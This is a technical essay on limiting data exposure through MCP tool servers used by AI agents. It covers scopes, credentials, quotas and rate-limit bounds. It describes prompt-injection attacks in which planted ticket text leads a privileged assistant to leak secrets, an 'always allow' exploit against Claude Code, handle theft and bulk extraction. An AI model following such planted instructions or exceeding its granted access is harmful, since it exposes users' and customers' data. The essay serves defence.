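Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security and that the rules stayed in force, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible because the rules worked for every account subject to them, and the assistant's account was exempt. Operators should therefore test row rules from the account that the tool server uses. Supabase also says that no customer has reported a data leak through MCP.

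Supabase already offered several restrictions. One limits the assistant to a single project, which wouldn't have helped here because the tickets and the private table were in the same database. Read-only mode, as Willison points out, would have stopped the assistant from writing the secrets into the ticket. But the assistant could still have read them, and if it was also connected to an email server, it could have emailed them out. An account that could read only the support tables would have stopped the attack at step 3.

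Supabase had also tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model not to follow instructions in them, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Supabase's main advice, repeated in its current documentation, is never to connect an agent to live data. That is sound advice for a developer with a test database, but Supabase concedes that many people now build directly on their live one, and they need narrow permissions the most.

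### Passing a credential on

A tool server often depends on another company's service. If the shop's server has to fetch an invoice from an outside accounting service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from forwarding the credential that the employee's client sent, even though that would be the easiest to program. The server may accept only credentials issued for itself, and it needs a separate credential from the accounting service's sign-in system to fetch the invoice.

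Forwarding works only if the accounting service accepts credentials meant for another service. Anyone who holds such a credential can then use it to call the accounting service directly, bypassing the rate limits and result caps on the shop's server. Model Context Protocol warns that the accounting service's log may also attribute requests to the wrong source, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same credential, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it on the others.

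The client helps limit a credential to one server by naming that server when it requests the credential. For example, the developer instructions for Asana, a project-management tool, include `resource=https://mcp.asana.com/v2` in the sign-in address. Asana calls this parameter optional, but MCP requires clients to send it. The parameter restricts the credential only if the sign-in service supports it, so the server still has to check the credential's audience.

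The rule against forwarding can lead operators to give the shop's server one administrator credential for the accounting service and use it for everybody, which recreates the Supabase problem. It would be better for each employee to connect her own accounting login once, and for the server to store the resulting credential and use it only for her calls. This is more work, and the stored credentials become an attractive target. GitHub recommends keeping such secrets in a dedicated management service with detailed access control, not in the server's configuration.

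### Starting narrow and asking for more

Scope minimisation means giving an agent few permissions at first and adding others when a task needs them. The employee's credential allows reading only. When she asks her assistant to correct a customer's phone number, the server refuses the call and states which label is missing:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
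  scope="customers:write",
  error_description="Permission to edit customers required"
```

The client adds the new label to those it already requested, sends the user to the sign-in page to approve them, and repeats the call with the new credential. MCP's term for this is step-up authorization. Under MCP, clients should retry only a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent, because retrying indefinitely would create another runaway loop.

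Granting few permissions at first limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential and makes it easier to cancel a credential without interrupting all of a user's work. It also shortens the first sign-in page. According to the Model Context Protocol, people decline when they see an excessive list of permissions.

An operator can undo these limits by putting every label in `scopes_supported`, a list that the server publishes, as if it were a catalogue. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any labels, the client requests every label on that list, so agents will ask for full access from the start. The list should contain only the labels that basic use requires.

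Permissions also build up. If the employee's assistant corrects a phone number on Monday and issues a refund on Tuesday, its credential may still allow edits and refunds when it summarises complaints on Wednesday. MCP deliberately has clients keep earlier labels, because an agent on a long task would otherwise lose a permission each time it gained one. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents may need additional privileges as new information becomes available. But the sign-in service is allowed to grant fewer labels than the client requests, so the shop can drop the refund label at each renewal and make the agent ask for it again.

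### How long a permission lasts

MCP recommends short-lived credentials to reduce the damage from a leak. In the Drift thefts, the intruders copied Cloudflare's support cases five days after they first logged in. A one-hour credential would have expired by then, although a thief who also had the refresh token, a second secret that a client can exchange for new credentials, could have obtained another.

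Long-lived secrets are still common. The security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers and found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on long-lived fixed secrets such as access keys (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*).

A credential can remain valid long after its user has left. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The call goes through because the signature, audience and labels are all correct. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that MCP has a standard way for a server to report a missing permission but none for requiring the user to prove she is still present. Reporting a missing permission is the wrong response here, because it leads the client to request more permission instead of proof that the user is there.

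The operator can build this check outside MCP. Before a refund, the server sends the employee to a web page that asks her to sign in again and shows the customer and the amount. The server then stores her approval with a fingerprint of the call's arguments. If she approves £40 and the agent sends £400, the fingerprint doesn't match and the server refuses. The approval should work only once and expire quickly. The page must also check that the person who opened it is the one whose agent made the request. Otherwise, someone could send the link to a colleague and trick them into approving a refund the colleague didn't request.

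### Handles need an owner

Handles, the short identifiers that have replaced sessions, also need a permission check. The shop's refund handle, `rf_82k`, may now be in chat logs or in an email that the agent wrote. If the server pays out to any signed-in caller who sends it, anyone who can sign in and has read those logs or that email can complete the refund.

*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes how text planted in a support ticket or tool response could give an attacker a valid handle without the attacker ever contacting the server. Kale treats the handle as a credential, but this is accurate only for servers that break MCP's rule against accepting possession of a handle as proof of identity.

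Model Context Protocol suggests storing the data under a key that combines the user and the handle, for example `employee-118:rf_82k`. The server takes the user from the verified credential, never from an argument. If a colleague sends the same handle, the server looks for `employee-240:rf_82k`, which doesn't exist. The server should reply as it would to an invented handle, so that it doesn't confirm that the refund exists. Handles should expire, and they should be random, since anyone who receives `refund-1041` can guess the next one.

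These checks prevent one user from using another's handle, but they can't stop a planted instruction from using a handle in its owner's conversation, because that call carries the owner's credential. A server without sign-in has no user to store the data under, so the data's only protection is a handle that is hard to guess and expires soon.

### The Asana fault

A missing boundary between customers can expose data even when every caller is honest. Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug, apparently present since the release, might have shown some customers' data to users in other organisations. Asana's notice to customers, quoted by UpGuard (2025), says the bug did not result from "a hack or malicious activity".

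According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task and project details, comments and uploaded files. Users were still limited to the kinds of object they could normally open, but those objects could belong to other organisations. UpGuard found no indication that anybody had exploited the bug or seen another company's data.

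SANS's *NewsBites* attributes the fault to incomplete enforcement of access controls. The callers had valid credentials and asked ordinary questions, which would not have triggered a rate limit. An assistant could also have mixed another company's tasks into a summary without its user noticing. Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved in recent weeks and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

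The server was offline until 17 June, and Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. On 5 June, Asana's status page, which IsDown's *Outage in Asana* copied, described the outage as maintenance. On 16 June, the day Asana notified the customers, the page mentioned a bug.

An operator can test for this kind of fault before a release by setting up two test accounts that belong to different customers and running a script that calls every tool from one account with the identifiers of the other's records. Any response that contains data indicates a fault. Searches need testing too, because they can return the other customer's records without being given an identifier.

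### How often the checks are missing

Zang and colleagues, whose ToolSiphon attack rebuilt datasets through ordinary questions, also surveyed how many published tools have permissions finer than access to the whole tool. They counted restrictions on documents, rows or fields, and rules for particular users, roles or customers, but not access keys that open the entire tool.

The team had a language model read the documentation of 4,626 tools that return data. For 2,600 of them (56.2%), it found no such restriction.

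| Source of the tools | Tools that return data | No fine-grained permissions documented |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | 1,938 | 65.3% |
| Ordinary web interfaces | 1,695 | 57.6% |
| LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data | 993 | 36.2% |

Documentation can leave out checks that exist, so the team also had Claude Code inspect the source code of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents. It found no fine-grained permission check in 560 of them (76.2%). That figure probably overstates how often data is unprotected, because a plugin may call a service that does its own checks. Even so, a plugin without a fine-grained check adds no protection of its own, and its callers can read whatever its credential can read.

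The same researchers also tested ToolSiphon against a back end that does check permissions for each record, and it recovered nothing above the attacker's permitted level. The lowest level covered half of the records. ToolSiphon recovered 69% of permitted records on average, so an attacker at the lowest level could expect to get about a third of the whole dataset. Without permission checks, it recovered about two thirds of the dataset under the same conditions.

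Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, covers a September report by OX Security on 15,465 MCP servers in three public registries. More than 2% of the 5,095 host names no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the old server and collect the credentials that clients still send to it. Those credentials could be very useful on other servers unless those servers checked the audience. The report also found that nearly 16% of the host names led to machines outside the United States, which matters to companies that must keep data in a particular country.

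Muncaster also cites a 2025 analysis in which Backslash Security found severe flaws, such as unchecked input and excessive permissions, in around 70 of 7,000 servers. That is about 1%, far below the majority in Zang and colleagues' survey. The figures don't conflict, because a tool can lack row permissions without being severely flawed, for instance if all its data is public.

### Prompts that people stop reading

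Starting with narrow access works only if people consider each request for more. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and its application asks an employee to approve each one, five seconds per prompt adds up to about 17 minutes a day. Most people would start clicking "allow" without looking, or turn the prompts off. Supabase recommends leaving manual approval on but warns that users will tire of it.

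OX Security tested what a user can expose by carelessly clicking "always allow" once. Its malicious server first requested a harmless file from Claude Code, which was running an old model, Haiku 3.5, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file that typically holds passwords and keys, and received it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow" and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary.

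Confirmations that the server itself requests are no more reliable. Supabase tells users to treat them as a guardrail, because some clients have rules that answer them automatically. The operator should therefore save confirmations for rare actions with serious consequences, such as refunds and exports, and collect them on a web page outside the client. Ordinary reads should need no confirmation, because the row rules and quotas already limit them.

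### Choosing scopes that people can manage

Fine-grained scopes are hard to design. A shop with 30 tools could give each one separate read and write scopes, but few employees would understand a sign-in page with 60 entries. The application can do little to explain them, because a general-purpose assistant isn't built around any particular server's scopes. A handful of scopes based on risk is probably enough, such as reading customer records, editing customer records, issuing refunds and exporting data. The Model Context Protocol recommends requesting related scopes together if tasks commonly need both, which saves the user a second interruption.

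The server can limit every call to the customers an employee looks after without labelling any rows, because the staff system already records those assignments. The limit is only as accurate as those records. If an employee moves to another job and nobody removes the Yorkshire region from her record, her agent can still reach that region's customers.

Even a correct scope can cover many records. An employee who answers the shop's phones may need the record of any of its 50,000 customers, because any of them may ring, so a fixed list of rows can't narrow her access. The server could instead allow access to a customer's record only while that customer has an open support ticket, which might leave a few dozen records within reach on a normal day. This fails if the agent can create tickets itself, since it could open one for every customer. It also makes work harder when a customer rings about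 something new and has no ticket yet. If the shop decides that the phone staff need the whole table, permissions can't stop one of their agents from copying it, so the daily quota has to limit how much the agent can copy.

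## Working out the worst case

An operator can combine the limits on call frequency, answer size and permission into one figure, the largest number of records that can leave the server in a given time:

`records disclosed in time T ≤ min(S, k × m × (b + rT))`

Here *S* is the number of records in scope, *k* the result cap, *m* the number of caller identities working together, *b* the burst size and *r* the refill rate. The token bucket lets each identity make at most *b* + *rT* calls in time *T*, and each answer contains at most *k* records. No caller can receive a record outside the scope, so the total can't exceed *S* either.

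The bound holds only under these assumptions:

- All the identities share one scope. If their scopes differ, *S* is the number of different records that they can reach between them.
- Every tool that reads the table draws on the same bucket and has the same cap. An export tool with its own allowance adds its own term.
- Only returned records count. Totals can also reveal facts about individuals, but the formula ignores them.
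- The table doesn't change during *T*. Otherwise, a caller can also collect new records and new versions of old ones.

A caller who pages through a list at full speed comes very close to this maximum, so an operator should treat it as a realistic loss.

### Two million customer records

Suppose an energy supplier runs a tool server that gives access to two million customer records. Each call returns at most 50 records. Each identity can make a burst of up to 60 calls, and its allowance refills at 60 calls a minute.

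In an hour, one identity can make 60 + (60 × 60) = 3,660 calls and receive 183,000 records. Extracting the whole table takes 40,000 calls. The first 60 can go through at once and the other 39,940 take a second each, or about 11 hours in all, so someone who starts at 8 p.m. has every record shortly after 7 a.m.

A stricter rate limit is a poor remedy. To make the copying last a year, the supplier would have to limit calls to about one every 13 minutes, and no agent could do useful work at that pace.

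Suppose the credential belongs to an account manager with 4,000 customers, and the server restricts her to their records. The most she or her agent can take falls by 99.8%, but they can still extract all 4,000 records in 20 seconds, using only 80 calls.

A quota of 1,000 distinct records a day slows this down. It adds a third term to the formula:

`records disclosed ≤ min(S, k × m × (b + rT), m × q × D)`

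where *q* is the daily quota and *D* is the number of calendar days that the period touches.

| Limits in force | Most records in one hour | Time to take everything in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit and result cap | 183,000 | About 11 hours |
| The same, with a scope of 4,000 | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
| The same, with a quota of 1,000 a day | 1,000, or 2,000 across midnight | Four calendar days |

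If the quota resets at midnight, a caller who starts just before midnight can finish the four-day copy in little more than 48 hours. If the quota applies to any 24-hour period, the copy takes at least 72 hours. Either way, the operator has time to notice an account that used its whole quota on the first day. Without the narrow scope, copying the full table under the same quota would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

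These figures are for one identity. Ten identities with access to the full table and no quota could copy it in about 66 minutes. If four account managers share the same 4,000 customers, their combined quotas cover all of them, and 20 calls from each would be enough to copy the records at once.

### A loop over a weekend

The supplier's rate limit does much less against a runaway loop. If an agent gets stuck at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until eight on Monday morning, it has 62 hours. The bucket lets through

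`60 + (60 × 60 × 62) = 223,260 calls`

and the agent never exceeds its limit. A per-minute limit alone therefore doesn't contain a runaway loop. It only fixes the speed at which the loop uses up money and computing capacity. If each call costs the supplier a penny, the weekend costs £2,232.60. The quota on distinct records doesn't stop repeated reads of the same record.

A quota of 2,000 calls a day would limit the loop to 8,000 calls, or £80, since the weekend spans four calendar days. A limit for each task can be tighter. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. In its experiments, a gateway limited each run of a task to 400 tool calls, and a separate deadline limited it to 35 minutes. At the supplier's rate limit, a loop would reach 400 calls in less than six minutes. But the supplier's server can't identify which calls belong to one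 task, so its quota has to allow for all of a user's calls in a day.

### Slack's limits on message history

In May 2025, the workplace chat service Slack introduced a rate limit and a result cap that together slow bulk reading considerably. They apply to two operations in its web API, `conversations.history`, which reads a channel, and `conversations.replies`, which reads a thread. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) sets the limits at one request a minute and 15 messages per request.

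| App | Limit for each operation | Time for two million messages through one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial, outside Slack's Marketplace, new or newly installed | 15 messages a minute | About 93 days |
| A company's own internal app | 1,000 messages per request, at least 50 requests a minute | At most 40 minutes |

Apps in the Marketplace, Slack's reviewed catalogue, keep their earlier limits, as do existing installations of commercial apps outside it. In an earlier version of the announcement, Slack had planned to apply the new limits to those installations from 2 September 2025, and then from 3 March 2026.

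Slack's *Rate limits* explains that the company counts requests per operation, per workspace and per app. An app can't raise its limit by using several employees' credentials in one workspace, because they all share that limit. But each of the two operations has a separate limit, so the app can read up to 43,200 messages a day, plus any short bursts Slack permits. Slack doesn't publish the burst size, so an outsider can't calculate the exact maximum.

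Slack's stated reason is that unvetted apps could use the two operations, which are meant for reading a comment or a thread, to extract large amounts of sensitive conversation. As an alternative, it offers a search interface that lets apps query messages without storing them. Slack also changed its terms of service. *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that the new terms prohibit bulk export, lasting copies and the use of the data in large language models, although many customers had relied on apps that copied and indexed their messages.

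Developers of such apps objected. Glean, which sells workplace search, told customers that the changes would stop them from adding Slack data to their Glean index, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Dust, which lets companies build AI assistants, suspended Slack message imports for new customers. APIs You Won't Hate's *About Slack's new rate limits* suggests that Slack may want to push customers towards its own AI products.

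Abbott (2025) makes the same accusation in *Buyer beware*, on the blog of Slack's competitor Zulip. She argues that Slack could have warned customers about unreviewed apps and let each workspace's owner approve them. She also notes that the Marketplace's guidelines allow Slack to reject apps that export or back up messages, so submitting an app for review won't always help.

Both critics also wrote that the limits applied to companies' internal tools, but Slack's current documentation exempts internal apps in general. The confusion is understandable, because in June 2025 Slack's *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) promised only that internal apps created before 29 May would keep their existing limits.

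The limits may well have a commercial motive, but that doesn't make them ineffective. Their main weakness as protection is the exemptions. A planted instruction can mislead a company's own agent as easily as a commercial one, and the agent could then read two million messages in 40 minutes. Reviewing an app also doesn't stop anyone from stealing its credentials, as happened with Drift. Abbott's proposal has the same gap, because an owner's approval doesn't limit how much an app can read.

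Exemptions from rate limits also have to work correctly. On 26 September 2025, a bug in the code Slack uses to distinguish types of app mistakenly applied rate limits to internal apps, which were meant to be exempt. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about three and a quarter hours.

### Many accounts

The bound grows in proportion to *m*, and on a server with open registration the caller chooses *m*. LinkedIn (2016) described this in a US federal court complaint against unknown persons who were copying its members' profiles. LinkedIn limits how much activity each member can start. The defendants allegedly registered thousands of fake accounts and spread their requests over many thousands of internet addresses, so that each account or address stayed below its limit. They also allegedly sent requests through a cloud provider that LinkedIn had exempted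 from some of its limits.

Closing accounts quickly may not be enough. LinkedIn sued another company, ProAPIs, in October 2025, alleging that it registered hundreds or thousands of fake accounts a day and that each typically lasted only a few hours but could copy hundreds of profiles in that time, according to iTnews' *LinkedIn sues alleged data scrapers that use millions of fake site accounts*. At that rate, even 300 new accounts a day copying 300 profiles each would collect 90,000 profiles a day. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026) reports that the companies reached an agreement in principle in February 2026.

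*m* must therefore include every account used during the period, even if only a few exist at any moment. Each new account starts with a full bucket. With the energy supplier's settings, a full bucket allows 60 × 50 = 3,000 records, so 667 new accounts with access to the whole table could copy it without waiting for a refill. Under the daily quota, copying it would take 2,000 accounts making 20 calls each.

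A well-funded attacker could reach numbers like these. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to train their own models on the answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out. One reselling service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

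In one of the campaigns, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing across accounts. An operator can look for the same signs, but a firm bound needs a limit that doesn't grow with *m*. The server could give all accounts less than a month old a joint quota of 5,000 distinct records a day. Copying two million records through new accounts would then take 400 days, however many accounts the attacker opened. But the attacker can use up the joint quota and leave none for honest new users, or avoid it by opening accounts and waiting a month.

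Fake accounts are less of a risk if only the energy supplier's own staff can sign in, because the supplier creates the accounts itself. In that case, *m* is the number of employees who collude or lose their credentials.

### Slow copying

A quota of 1,000 records a day still allows 365,000 a year. For employees who need access to the whole table, the supplier could add a second quota of 5,000 distinct records a quarter, which would lower the yearly maximum to 20,000. This would limit slow extraction over many days, while the daily quota would still limit how much someone can take before anyone reacts.

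Delay is more useful when the data changes. Jayapandian, Noble and colleagues (2004) propose slowing down callers to defend against database copying. Under their assumptions, the operator can delay someone copying a large part of the data orders of magnitude longer than someone making ordinary queries. If records change fast enough, the first ones copied are out of date before the last ones arrive, so the copier never has a complete and current copy.

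An app under Slack's new limit can never catch up through `conversations.history` if a company writes more than 21,600 channel messages a day. A slow copy of the energy supplier's current prices would also soon lose its value, but a slow copy of dates of birth would stay useful because they don't change.

### Harm from very few records

The bound counts every record as equally harmful. Suppose an employee of the energy supplier uses her assistant to find the new address of a former partner who has moved to get away from her. She needs only one call and one record, which even a quota of ten a day would allow. Permissions are the better protection here. The supplier could require a separate scope for the records of at-risk customers and grant it to only a few trained employees.

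A caller can also learn a value that the server never returns. *Rank-Based Inference over Web Databases* (2014) describes attacks that infer hidden values from the order of search results. Suppose the supplier hides the size of each customer's debt but sorts the list by it. A caller who can create test customers gives one a debt of £500 and sees whether it appears above or below the target, then tries £250 or £750, and so on. Ten steps are enough to find a debt between £0 and £1,000 to the nearest pound or so. The server may record only the target and a few test customers as disclosed. The paper suggests delaying the appearance of new records in search results, which slows the attack but inconveniences honest users. The supplier could instead sort by name for callers who aren't allowed to see debts, though this would make the list less useful.

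### Writes

When a tool changes data, the damage may depend little on the number of calls. If the supplier's server has a tool called `disconnect_supply`, one mistaken call can cut off a household with medical equipment. That call takes one credit from the bucket, the same as a lookup, so no rate limit above zero prevents it. Such a tool needs a person's approval before each call, or shouldn't exist.

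A limit on the total can contain damage that adds up across calls. If the server's only other limit is £50 per refund, the bucket allows £183,000 of refunds in an hour. *RATION* (2026), a method for controlling what agents may do, distinguishes a limit on a numeric argument in one call from a limit on the number of calls or the accumulated value. Refunds need both. Limits of £50 per refund and £500 a day would reduce the worst day's total to £500. *RATION* uses a language model to extract such limits from the user's request. The tool server's operator can't see that request, so they have to set the limits from knowledge of the job.

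A tool that changes many records at once needs a cap on the number it may change. Without one, a call to `delete_customers` with no filter could empty the table. The server can make the change provisionally, count the affected rows, and cancel the change if there are more than 20. Even with this cap, an hour of calls could delete 73,200 records, so the tool also needs a quota. The supplier can restore deleted records from a backup, but it may never recover a refund.

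### Counting distinct records

To enforce a quota on distinct records, the server keeps a list of the record identifiers that each caller has received that day. It checks each answer before sending it:

1. It compares the identifiers in the answer with the caller's list.
2. It counts those that are new.
3. If they fit within the remaining quota, it adds them to the list and sends the answer.
4. If not, it removes the excess records and states that the quota has cut the answer short.

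Records the caller has already received don't count toward the quota again, so an employee can look up the same customer all day. The server must check and update the list of received records in one atomic step, or an agent that sends ten calls at once could exceed the quota.

The lists take little storage. A list of 1,000 eight-byte identifiers takes 8 kilobytes, so lists for 10,000 callers take 80 megabytes, before the storage system's overhead. Like a rate limit, the quota needs one count shared by all the machines that run the server. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, recommends a shared quota service here, because its own safeguard works only within a single program. Such a service adds a step to every read, and the operator has to decide whether reads stop when the service fails. Reads of personal data probably should stop, since an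 attacker could otherwise disable the quota by overloading the service.

The lists show who has looked at whom, which is itself sensitive, so the operator should protect them and delete them when the quota period ends. They also work only if every answer has record identifiers, and a total has none. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes a stricter rule for tools that return totals, under which the server refuses a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would isolate too few people. Tracking past queries for this rule takes a lot of computation, and users can get round the rule by pooling their answers, as they can with a quota on records.

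A quota can also stop people during an emergency, when they need to read more than usual. In July 2023, Twitter tried to combat data scraping by limiting how many posts an account could read in a day. DW's *Elon Musk applies temporary limits on reading Twitter posts* (2023) gives the limits as 10,000 for verified accounts, 1,000 for unverified ones and 500 for new unverified ones. During storms in Colorado soon afterwards, the National Weather Service office in Boulder could not read most posts and asked people to send their reports another way, according to Denver7's *Twitter's cap on posts disrupts crucial data flow during severe weather events*.

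The energy supplier would have the same problem during a large power cut, when staff must check thousands of vulnerable customers in an afternoon. It could let a duty manager raise the quota for a few hours, using a page that agents can't reach. A reader with good reason to go through most of a small collection needs a standing exception instead.

Before switching on a quota, the operator can run it for a few weeks without enforcing it and count whom it would have stopped.
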